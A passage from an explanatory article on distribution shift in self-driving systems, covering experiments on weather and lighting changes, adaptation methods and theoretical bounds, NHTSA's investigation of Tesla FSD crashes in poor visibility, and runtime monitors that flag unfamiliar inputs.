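The effects of combined changes were not additive. Moving to the city at night reduced success slightly less than either change alone, although the two separate reductions sum to about 62%. One network, for example, succeeded in 92.1% of tests on rural roads at night, 60.6% in the city by day and 84.8% in the city at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that it did better in the city at night than by day because street lighting brings out the edges it relies on. VISTA builds its scenes from recordings, so another possibility is that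 the urban daytime recordings contain harder roads.

Combining a change of season with nightfall had the opposite effect. Networks trained in spring succeeded in 77% of tests on average after a single change, but moving them to summer nights reduced their success rate by 81%. A developer who tested each factor separately would not have predicted either result.

The type of model mattered at least as much as the type of change. The researchers compared a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the image, with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and computes how they relate to each other. They also placed a small transformer on top of three existing image models, DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2, which other developers had trained on very large image collections. They kept these models' parameters fixed and trained only the driving part.

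| Model | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
| Transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| DINO and transformer | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| CLIP and transformer | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2 and transformer | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2,355 ms |

The CNN and the plain transformer both succeeded in every test under their training conditions. Most of the transformer's drop in success rate, and almost all of the CNN's, came with the first change to those conditions.

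The driving recordings contained no night or snow, but the image collections used to train DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 probably did. The results with these models therefore do not show that a network can cope with such conditions without any examples of them. The better results also take time to compute. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 33 metres while BLIP-2 processed one image. An 89% success rate is poor for driving. If one run in nine fails and each run lasts 6.7 seconds, the car fails about once a minute.

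Giving the transformer 16 successive frames instead of one lowered its average success under changed conditions from 57.2% to 49.2%. The paper describes the multi-frame networks as more resilient to the first change, because the 16-frame transformer's success fell only from 61.0% to 60.5%. However, its success rate had far less room to fall, because it already failed in 39% of tests in its training conditions.

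The evidence on training data is mixed. Mallak and Maalouf report that average success was 11.8 points higher with 14 recorded drives than with 5, but the 5 drives were from spring and the 14 from summer. When all the drives were from summer, going from 5 to 14 raised success by 4.8 points. A network trained on winter snow succeeded in 98% of tests with one change from its training conditions, compared with 65% for the summer network. However, the paper's detailed table includes only one test condition that differs from winter snow in a single factor, and that change, from cars to animals, is mild. With two changes, the winter and summer networks performed about equally well.

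More varied training data produced clearer gains. Adding rural night drives to the training data of the BLIP-2 network raised its success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered it by 1.7 points in the original conditions. Also adding daytime city drives raised success in the city in rain from 78.7% to 93.1%, although the training data still contained no rain. Success on snowy winter roads fell from 99.4% to 94.1%. Each figure comes from about 100 runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

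### Trajectory predictors

Trajectory predictors work from a map and the positions of road users, so darkness or snow does not change their inputs directly, but unfamiliar traffic does. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) scored about 45,000 recorded Waymo scenarios by how demanding the surrounding traffic was for the car. They withheld the most demanding 15% from training and tested five predictors on those scenarios.

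Each predictor proposed six paths. On average, the best path's endpoint was 10.9% farther from the true endpoint in the withheld scenarios than in familiar ones. The collision rate, the share of scenarios in which a predicted path came within 25 cm of another road user's actual path, rose by 25.6%. With a random split of the same data, both measures changed by less than 1%. Trajectory predictors therefore also get worse outside their training distribution, and average distance error understates the part of this decline that matters most for safety.

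AutoBot had the largest relative rise in collision rate of the predictors, from 2.2% to 3.2%, but still had the lowest rate. The other three transformer-based predictors ended between 6.6% and 7.8%, higher than the 5.3% of a simple baseline with no information about the map or other road users.

### Synthetic images and adaptation to new conditions

If a training set has too little fog or snow, engineers can alter the images they have, a method called data augmentation. Michaelis and colleagues repainted every training image with the texture of a randomly chosen painting, then trained the detector on both the originals and the repainted copies so that it would rely less on texture and more on shape. On Cityscapes, the average score under corruption rose from 12.2 to 17.2 and the score in the densest fog from 18.7 to 26.2, while the score on clean images stayed almost the same (36.4 and 36.3).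 The gains on real photographs were much smaller, from 21.5 to 22.5 at night and from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow.

Engineers can also add synthetic rain or fog to the training data. Michaelis and colleagues cite Volk and co-workers, who improved a detector's results on real rain by training it with artificial rain. They also cite Geirhos and co-workers, who found that training on one kind of corruption did not help with others. Synthetic weather therefore helps mainly with the kinds of weather that engineers thought to simulate.

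Domain adaptation uses unlabelled recordings from the new conditions, which saves the cost of annotation. Unlike importance weighting, it adds new inputs. Sun, Segu and colleagues tested it in *SHIFT* on a synthetic dataset of 2.5 million labelled frames, in which they could vary time of day, cloud, rain and fog. The model had to assign every pixel to a class, such as road or pedestrian, and was scored on the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

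The researchers used a method called ADVENT, in which one network labels the pixels and a second uses the pattern of uncertainty in the first network's output to classify each image as coming from the old or new conditions. The first network is trained to make its outputs for the two conditions indistinguishable. The researchers adapted it either directly to the new condition or in small steps through intermediate ones, such as dusk on the way to night. It scored 83.6 in clear daytime weather, where it had been trained.

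| | Night | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.8 | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| Direct adaptation | 45.3 | 61.0 | 59.1 |
| Adaptation in steps | 47.3 | 64.9 | 57.3 |

Adaptation recovered at most 36% of the performance lost in rain and 11% of the performance lost at night. In fog it made the network perform worse, and adapting in steps made it worse still, which Sun and colleagues do not explain.

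These results also show that the difficulty of a given kind of weather varies between models. Rain hurt this pixel-labelling network more than fog did, but an object detector tested on the same dataset kept 88% of its score in rain and only 45% in fog. At night that detector kept 33%, while Faster R-CNN kept 72% on the real BDD100K images. The losses were generally in the same direction in the simulator and the real dataset, but the simulated numbers cannot replace a test on real roads.

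Test-time adaptation changes the parameters while the car is driving. Without labels, the software cannot compute the usual loss, so TENT, the method that Sun and colleagues used, reduces the entropy of the predictions instead:

H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k.

For two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 0.69, while 99% and 1% give 0.06. Lowering the entropy makes the network more confident in its leading guess, which helps if that guess is usually right but reinforces the mistake if it is wrong.

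Test-time adaptation worked better than the alternatives when few recordings of the new condition were available, but adaptation in steps did better with more recordings. When a network used test-time adaptation on a simulated drive from day to night, it improved at night but got worse at its original daytime task, and it did not regain its daytime accuracy when daylight returned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Sun and colleagues conclude that such a network cannot safely go back into use in its original conditions.

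### A bound on the loss, and when adaptation cannot help

The first section wrote deployment error as training-distribution error plus an unknown amount Δ. Ben-David and colleagues published a theorem in 2006, and extended it in 2010, that limits Δ. For a model f that chooses between two classes,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D(P, Q) + λ.

Engineers can estimate the first term, R_P(f), with a held-out test. D measures how much the training and deployment inputs differ. Any two models of the kind the engineers are using will disagree on some fraction of the training inputs and some fraction of the deployment inputs. D is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of such models (usually written as half the "HΔH-divergence"). Estimating D requires inputs from both distributions but no labels.

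The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any model h of that kind can reach. If λ is small, one model could do well in both places, even if the engineers have not found it.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest joint error. Wherever f is wrong in deployment, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the rate at which they disagree in deployment. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement in training. There, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

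Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version of the bound that is easier to calculate, replacing D with the total variation distance and λ with the average disagreement between the correct labels in the two places. In the earlier fog example, where fog's share rose by 4.9 percentage points and the correct labels stayed the same, the bound is 1.04% + 4.9%, or 5.94%, about twice the true deployed error of 2.95%.

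The bound soon becomes useless as shifts get larger. Lu and colleagues found that the distributions of traffic scenarios in two regions differed by at least 33 percentage points in total variation. For a model that takes those scenario descriptions as input, this version of the bound could not guarantee an error below 33% in the new region, however well the model performed in the old one.

The bound is more useful for showing what adaptation can change. Methods such as ADVENT are meant to reduce D by making the network respond similarly to the two sets of images. They use no labels from the new place, so they cannot measure λ.

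A driver may turn right at a red light in most of the United States but not in New York City. If 10% of frames in both places show a red light with no sign, and the images are identical, then D is zero and adaptation has nothing to align. A model that receives only the image must give the same answer in both places, so its error rates in the two places add up to 100% on these frames, and λ is at least 10%. The engineers need labels from New York or an extra input that gives the car's location.

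Adaptation can also do harm when label frequencies differ between places. In the earlier example, 2% of candidate boxes in the suburbs contained a pedestrian and 20% in the city. If adaptation gives the final layer's inputs the same distribution in both places, the detector must report pedestrians at the same rate in both. Its error rates in the two places then add up to at least 18 percentage points, even if the original images contained enough information to get every box right.

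This helps to explain why Wang and colleagues' size correction worked so well without labelled scenes. It used the average length of an American car, which gives information about the correct outputs in the new place that unlabelled lidar recordings do not supply on their own. Engineers also cannot adapt a system to a condition they have no recordings of, unless the car adapts when it first encounters that condition.

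### Does better ordinary accuracy carry over?

In practice, models with the same test score often perform similarly after a shift, although the bound allows them to perform very differently. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a rescaling that spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line for many pairs of datasets. Accuracy on familiar data accounted for 99% of the variation between models' accuracies in a test with artificial fog, and 98% for satellite images from later years.

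Models whose accuracy on familiar and shifted data follows such a line still lose accuracy under shift, often a great deal, but a model that does better on familiar data nearly always does better on shifted data too. More training data of the same kind, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. If this held for driving, a developer could improve the ordinary test score and expect results in unfamiliar conditions to improve too.

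Some driving-related evidence suggests that object detectors that do better on clean images also do better on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues gave the detector Faster R-CNN larger image-processing networks, which raised its score on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, from 36.3 to 41.3. Its score on corrupted versions of the photographs rose by almost the same amount, from 18.2 to 23.4.

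Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear trend between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The trend also did not hold for images with random noise. None of their datasets came from driving.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes conditions in which models that are more accurate on data like their training data are less accurate after a distribution shift. Wrong labels in the training data and many input features irrelevant to the correct answer can together be enough to cause this. A model can fit a wrong label by relying on irrelevant features, and may then make mistakes when those features change in deployment. The paper proves that the resulting error can be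 large for linear classifiers, which are much simpler than a car's networks. Driving datasets could contain both problems, for instance pedestrians whom annotators overlooked and backgrounds typical of one city.

Mallak and Maalouf found a clearer exception. The CNN and the transformer both scored perfectly in their training conditions, but after one change to those conditions the transformer succeeded in 63% of tests and the CNN in 41%. An ordinary test on which both models score perfectly cannot show which will perform better at night. Similarly, Michaelis and colleagues' repainted images improved results in fog by 40% without improving the score on clean images.

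Ordinary accuracy is an even weaker guide to whether software can detect unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers on that task. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the level of a standard network. Above that, it declined very slightly (rank correlation −0.08), so a developer choosing among good classifiers would learn almost nothing about detection from their accuracy.

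## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes, changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. It uses only cameras to see the road, and the driver has to supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, is examining nine crashes on public roads in which FSD was on and visibility was poor. The conditions were similar to those in the weather experiments, where the researchers knew what their training data lacked, but Tesla has not published what its training data contained.

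### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA began with a preliminary evaluation, PE24031. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian. In its first questions to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA defined reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear for itself. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can address them, so the investigation largely leaves out the day-to-night shift that hurt performance so much in the experiments.

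In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more technical stage. The closing summary of the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's opening summary for EA26002 (2026) raises the estimated number of cars with FSD from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million, now including newer model years.

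| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to drop radar and adds a detector for poor visibility |
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD strikes and kills a pedestrian |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the detector |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens PE24031 |
| April 2025 | Tesla claims to have eliminated the glare problem |
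| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA closes PE24031 and opens EA26002 |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests |

NHTSA also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024 it was a failure to detect poor visibility or respond to it appropriately. It is now a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to recognise that poor visibility has impaired the system and to warn the driver. The new wording would not cover a car that drove badly in fog but gave its driver a timely warning.

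### A detector in place of radar

Teslas used to have a forward-facing radar, which measures the distance and relative speed of objects from the echoes of radio waves. Glare does not affect radar, and radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than visible light. But older car radars produced only a coarse picture and could register a bridge as an obstacle in the lane.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave his reasons for removing radar. He wrote that ordinary radar "reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would be safer, although he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be even better. When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose which to rely on, and either choice can be wrong. Electrek also reports that Tesla's engineers tried to talk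 him out of the change.

*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that complaints about cars slowing for no reason increased when Tesla switched to cameras alone. If radar had been the main cause of false alarms, removing it should have reduced them, so the increase is evidence against Musk's view. The evidence is weak because complaints also rose after a recall drew attention to the problem.

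Tesla sent its cars the degradation detector in a software update as it moved to cameras alone. NHTSA's second set of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), names a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker", apparently the original detector and its update. For each, the investigators ask for the size of the training, validation and test sets and the threshold at which it reports a problem, so they evidently regard both as trained classifiers. If they are right, the detector has the same weakness as the network it monitors, and may treat a kind of glare that was rare in its own training data as normal. Other runtime monitors (components that judge during driving whether another component's output can be trusted) can have this weakness too.

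Choosing the threshold is difficult because impaired vision is rare. Suppose the cameras are impaired for one minute of driving in a thousand, and the detector flags 95% of those minutes and 1% of the clear ones. In 100,000 minutes it would raise 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the alerts. With a higher threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alerts but miss more of the impaired minutes.

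NHTSA asked Tesla about this compromise, requesting details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any rise in missed cases. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Without the chime, a driver looking away from the screen could easily miss the alert.

### Late warnings and an incomplete count

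NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The public summaries do not give speeds or warning times for individual crashes, or identify which crashes happened in glare, fog or dust.

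By a rough calculation, a driver travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop. At 65 mph the car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, so a driver alerted less than 3.6 seconds before reaching a stationary vehicle cannot avoid hitting it by braking alone. In fog that limits the view to 50 metres, the same driver could stop in time only at 40 mph or less. A useful detector would therefore warn the driver when the car enters the fog, before any obstacle is visible.

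Tesla began work on its update the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA does not give Tesla's reason. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla estimated that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected 3 of the 9" crashes. An earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, so by this estimate the update would have prevented at most three. The estimate gives little idea of how well the update works in poor visibility generally. The nine crashes are not a random sample, because they exclude drives in which the detector worked and the driver took over. Even if they were, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

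The true number of crashes may also be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The labels here are apparently tags on crash records, not the correct outputs used in training. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period under review. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, a crash can also destroy the equipment that transmits the car's data, in which case Tesla's automated reporting system receives nothing. Severe crashes would therefore be more likely to go uncounted.

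NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for the engineering analysis. A driver who hits something in fog may have no reason to suspect that a visibility detector was at fault.

### When the image contains too little, and when the model has seen too little

A camera-only system can miss a car in glare or fog for two reasons that look the same from outside the system. The image may contain no trace of the car, in which case no training set would enable the network to detect it. Or the car may be faintly visible, but the network fails to detect it because it was trained on too few similar images.

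Glare can remove information at the sensor. Each pixel measures light only up to a maximum, say 10,000 units. If low sun puts 14,000 units on the pixels that show the back of a car and 18,000 on those that show the road beside it, they all record 10,000. The image then has no edge between car and road, and that part of it would look the same if the road were empty.

Fog removes information gradually. In a standard model, the contrast that remains at distance d is

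c(d) = c₀ · 0.05^(d/V),

where c₀ is the contrast in clear air and V the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. Take a car whose rear differs from its background by 100 brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. At 25 metres, the difference is still 22 levels, which a suitably trained network could probably use. At 100 metres, it is a quarter of one level, and rounding erases most of that. A single fog bank can therefore cause both failures, at different distances.

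The error under the deployment distribution Q can be split accordingly:

R_Q(f) = R*_Q + (R_Q(f) − R*_Q).

R*_Q is the lowest error that any model could reach from these images. If half of a set of identical white frames hide a car, every model gets at least half of the set wrong. The part in brackets is model f's extra error, and better training can shrink only that part.

Training on Michaelis and colleagues' repainted images recovered about 42% of the score that the detector had lost in dense fog. The foggy test images were unchanged, so at least that much of the loss did not come from missing information. Tesla's cameras, networks and training data are different, so this percentage does not apply to FSD.

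The degradation detector has an easier task than the network that detects cars, because a classifier can learn to recognise a white frame even though no car is visible in it. Better training might therefore correct the defect that NHTSA alleges, even when the car ahead is invisible. It would not help a driver who comes round a bend into low sun a second before impact, because even an immediate alert would be too late.

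According to NHTSA, Tesla claimed in an April 2025 earnings call to have made a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. Processing often compresses a wide range of brightness into fewer levels. If it turned everything above 6,000 units white, a network given the raw values could still distinguish 7,000 from 8,000. Raw values would not help it distinguish 14,000 from 18,000 in the example above, because the sensor recorded both as 10,000.

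On this reading, the method could recover details that processing discards, but not those lost when light exceeds the sensor's range, and it would help little in thick fog. Tesla would also have to train the network on raw values to avoid a new mismatch between training and inference. NHTSA has asked for a technical description of the method, the test results, and an assessment of whether the method would have improved detection in each crash.

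### Evidence that would separate the two

In one of its July 2026 requests, NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. In another, it asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the detector's training, validation and test sets contained, and how often the detector was right and wrong. If the training set had very few such examples, that would be a plausible explanation for the missed alerts, but it would not prove the cause, since a model can succeed on inputs that its training data lacked.

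For some of the crashes, the recordings could show whether the cameras captured enough information to detect the other vehicle in time. They did if engineers can find the vehicle in the raw frames early enough to stop. If every pixel in that area is at its maximum value, that frame lacked the information. A person's failure to see the vehicle is weaker evidence that the information was missing, because software can sometimes use differences too faint for the eye.

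A controlled experiment could help show whether the network misses cars in fog and glare because such images are unfamiliar or because they contain too little information. Engineers could drive towards a target vehicle in real fog and glare with cameras and a radar running, then train the network on increasing numbers of these images and test it on separate drives. The radar would have to supply the vehicle's position in images where annotators could not see it. If the network kept missing fewer cars as the training set grew, unfamiliarity was at least part of the problem. If the misses levelled off while the radar still detected the same cars, missing information would be the more likely cause, though the engineers would also need to try a larger network before concluding this.

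Tesla may already have done related work. During the preliminary evaluation, it gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and the agency now wants the test records and internal messages behind it. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis in which radar detected what cameras missed, but the contents are not public and the title is weak evidence for such a confident claim.

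### The supervising driver

Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. It has described FSD as requiring "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. On this view, a driver who meets fog should slow down or take over without waiting for an alert, which is reasonable when the driver can see the fog as well as the cameras can.

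But the driver cannot see how well the cameras are working. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gives the example of condensation inside a camera's housing, which someone looking through a clear windscreen would not notice. The automation complacency that investigators described after the Tempe crash also weakens supervision. In its July letter, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

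Some of Tesla's publicity makes its position harder to defend. The company posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether these and 13 other examples are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. In an earlier message, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, questioned Tesla about statements that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

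NHTSA also cited the visibility investigation when it asked about Tesla's plan to build a driverless taxi service on FSD. A driverless car has no one to alert, so it has to slow down or stop safely on its own when its cameras fail.

### An open case

Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the upgrade to an engineering analysis means NHTSA has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. This is not a finding of defect, and the agency can still close the case without a recall. It closed the investigation into needless braking after Tesla updated the software and complaints fell. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027.

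Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In a memo that month, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer the question about reducing false detections. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, still described the investigation as active. No report of a recall or closure has followed.

The public may not see the evidence even if Tesla supplies all of it. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their answers confidential. When Land Line checked the agency's page for the investigation, nearly all of the 55 documents there were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

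## Can a vehicle detect that an input is unfamiliar?

Tesla has not published error rates for its degradation detector, a runtime monitor. Researchers have built other monitors and reported how many failures these monitors predict and how often they raise false alarms. In the simplest approach, which needs no separate monitor, the software could treat the model's low confidence in its output as a warning.

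### Why a model's own confidence is a poor warning

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. The classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Engineers often improve calibration by temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a constant T before applying softmax. They choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on the validation set.

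Temperature scaling does not help detect an object outside the list of classes. In the earlier example, softmax gave "vehicle" 94% for both a car and a loose horse. With T = 2, both fall to 74%. No value of T can separate them, because the differences between the class scores are the same for both.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether classifiers stay calibrated under distribution shift. They trained the classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for small photographs in ten classes.

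| Method | Median distortion | Worst quarter of distortions |
|---|---|---|
| One network, unadjusted | 12.7 | 28.8 or more |
| One network with temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 or more |
| Average of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 or more |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but less well as they became stronger. On a dataset of advertising clicks, the adjusted probabilities were worse under shift than the unadjusted ones. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks, gave the best results on the photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. When classifiers trained on handwritten digits were given letters, most methods still produced confident answers, which were all wrong because the classifiers could only answer with digits.

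### Reconstruction error

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor that uses only the camera images and needs no access to the driving network. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. They use only images from normal driving, so the network usually rebuilds other kinds of image less accurately.
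2. For each image, the software computes the reconstruction error, e = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where xᵢ is a pixel value, x′ᵢ its rebuilt version and N the number of values.
3. Engineers fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In the paper's example, its shape is 15 and its rate 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038.
4. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold at the error that normal images exceed that often. For this curve, the threshold is 0.056 for a rate of 5% and 0.065 for 1%.
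5. During driving, the software averages the errors of recent frames and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

The researchers tested the monitor in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. They used behaviour cloning to train three networks to steer around three tracks. In normal conditions, all three networks could drive several laps without colliding or leaving the road, either of which counted as a failure. The researchers then ran 72 simulations of two laps each, at up to 30 mph. Some kept the normal conditions, and the others had a day and night cycle, one kind of weather (rain, snow or fog), or both. The strength of each effect rose and fell over 60 seconds.

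The recordings were divided into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it occurred in a window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The table shows the results for a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over the compressed numbers.

| | Threshold set for 5% | Threshold set for 1% |
|---|---|---|
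| Failures predicted | 77.0% | 55.9% |
| Safe windows with a false alarm, changed conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Safe windows with a false alarm, normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction reports that 77% of failures were predicted with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but its detailed results give a false-alarm rate of 4.6% at the threshold used to reach 77%.

Predictions remained almost as good six seconds before a failure. Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be because the weather added in their tests changed gradually and was present for much of each run. An alarm six seconds before a crash may indicate only heavy rain, which was also present at many moments when no crash followed. They also scored the monitor on recorded images, so the experiment does not show that a car could have used the alarms to avoid the failures.

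The monitor's performance depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. A convolutional autoencoder predicted only 3.6% of failures at the looser threshold. Stocco and Tonella's *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a problem that may explain this. If the compressed version of an image keeps too much information, the autoencoder can rebuild unfamiliar images well too, so their errors stay low. If it keeps too little, the autoencoder rebuilds even normal images badly and the monitor raises false alarms.

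### Alarms per hour

At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% would wrongly flag 1,800 of them, an average of one every two seconds. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, the monitor could wrongly flag only one frame in 3.6 million.

The simulator results are for three-second windows, and an hour has 1,200 of them. With a false alarm rate of 4.6%, a driver in normal conditions would get about 55 false alarms an hour. The stricter threshold would reduce this to two or three, but it missed 44% of failures.

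As in the Tesla example, most alarms would be false even with a much better monitor. In the changed conditions, 28% of the alarms at the looser threshold preceded a failure, but failures were common, with about one window in 17 preceding one. If a car had one failure in 1,000 hours of normal driving, the same monitor would raise about 55,000 false alarms for each failure.

Averaging over time removes some false alarms. A single odd frame can push the error over the threshold, but it has little effect on the average of many frames. If the errors of k frames each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

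σ² · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

In the example, 5% of normal frames exceed the threshold of 0.056. If successive errors were independent (ρ = 0), an average over ten frames would exceed it less than one time in a million. With ρ = 0.9, the average would still exceed it about 4% of the time. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so the second case is closer to real driving. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about longer periods: a car's training data may mix many kinds of weather, but a single trip will probably have only one.

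Averaging also delays the alarm. Suppose the software averages the error over 30 frames, or three seconds, and the error jumps from its normal 0.038 to 0.08 when the car enters fog. The average passes the alarm threshold of 0.056 after 13 frames, or 1.3 seconds. At 30 mph, the car travels about 17 metres in that time. If the error rises only to 0.06, the alarm takes 2.5 seconds and the car travels about 34 metres. A hazard that raises the error to 0.08 for one second never triggers the alarm.

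Engineers can also reduce false alarms by retraining the monitor. Stocco and Tonella found that the main cause of the false alarms was an unbalanced training set, in which some normal scenes were much rarer than others. Their system collects images that triggered an alarm while the car was driving well, judged for instance by its distance from the centre of the lane. It then retrains the autoencoder to rebuild these images better. An autoencoder needs no labels, so nobody has to annotate the images by hand. In the same simulator, the method greatly reduced false alarms without reducing the share of failures predicted. However, retraining can also make the monitor accept scenes that the driving network cannot handle.

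### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble of several models, trained on the same examples from different random starting parameters, can also serve as a monitor. Training pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar scenes, but their answers can differ on unfamiliar ones. The software can measure this disagreement without knowing which answer is right.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used this idea in planning. Each of their models estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a path y in a scene x. The score is the logarithm of this likelihood, log q_k(y | x) for model k, and the disagreement about a path is the variance of its scores:

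u(y) = Var_k [ log q_k(y | x) ].

The software also uses the scores to choose a path. One version of the planner compares the lowest score each path gets from any model and picks the path where that score is highest. The table gives invented scores for three paths through an unfamiliar junction.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −12 | −8 | −12 | 20.7 |
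| B | −9 | −1 | −10 | −10 | 16.2 |
| C | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 | 0.2 |

Model 1 alone would choose path A, and model 2 alone would choose path B, but in each case the other two models rate that path as very unlikely for an expert. The pessimistic planner chooses path C, which all three models rate as fairly likely. A milder version that averages the scores would also choose C here.

The researchers trained the models on drives through one town in the CARLA simulator, then tested them on kinds of road those drives didn't include. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

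| Unfamiliar road | One model | Average of the models | Most pessimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at unusual angles | 74.3% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Hills | 70.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 20.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |

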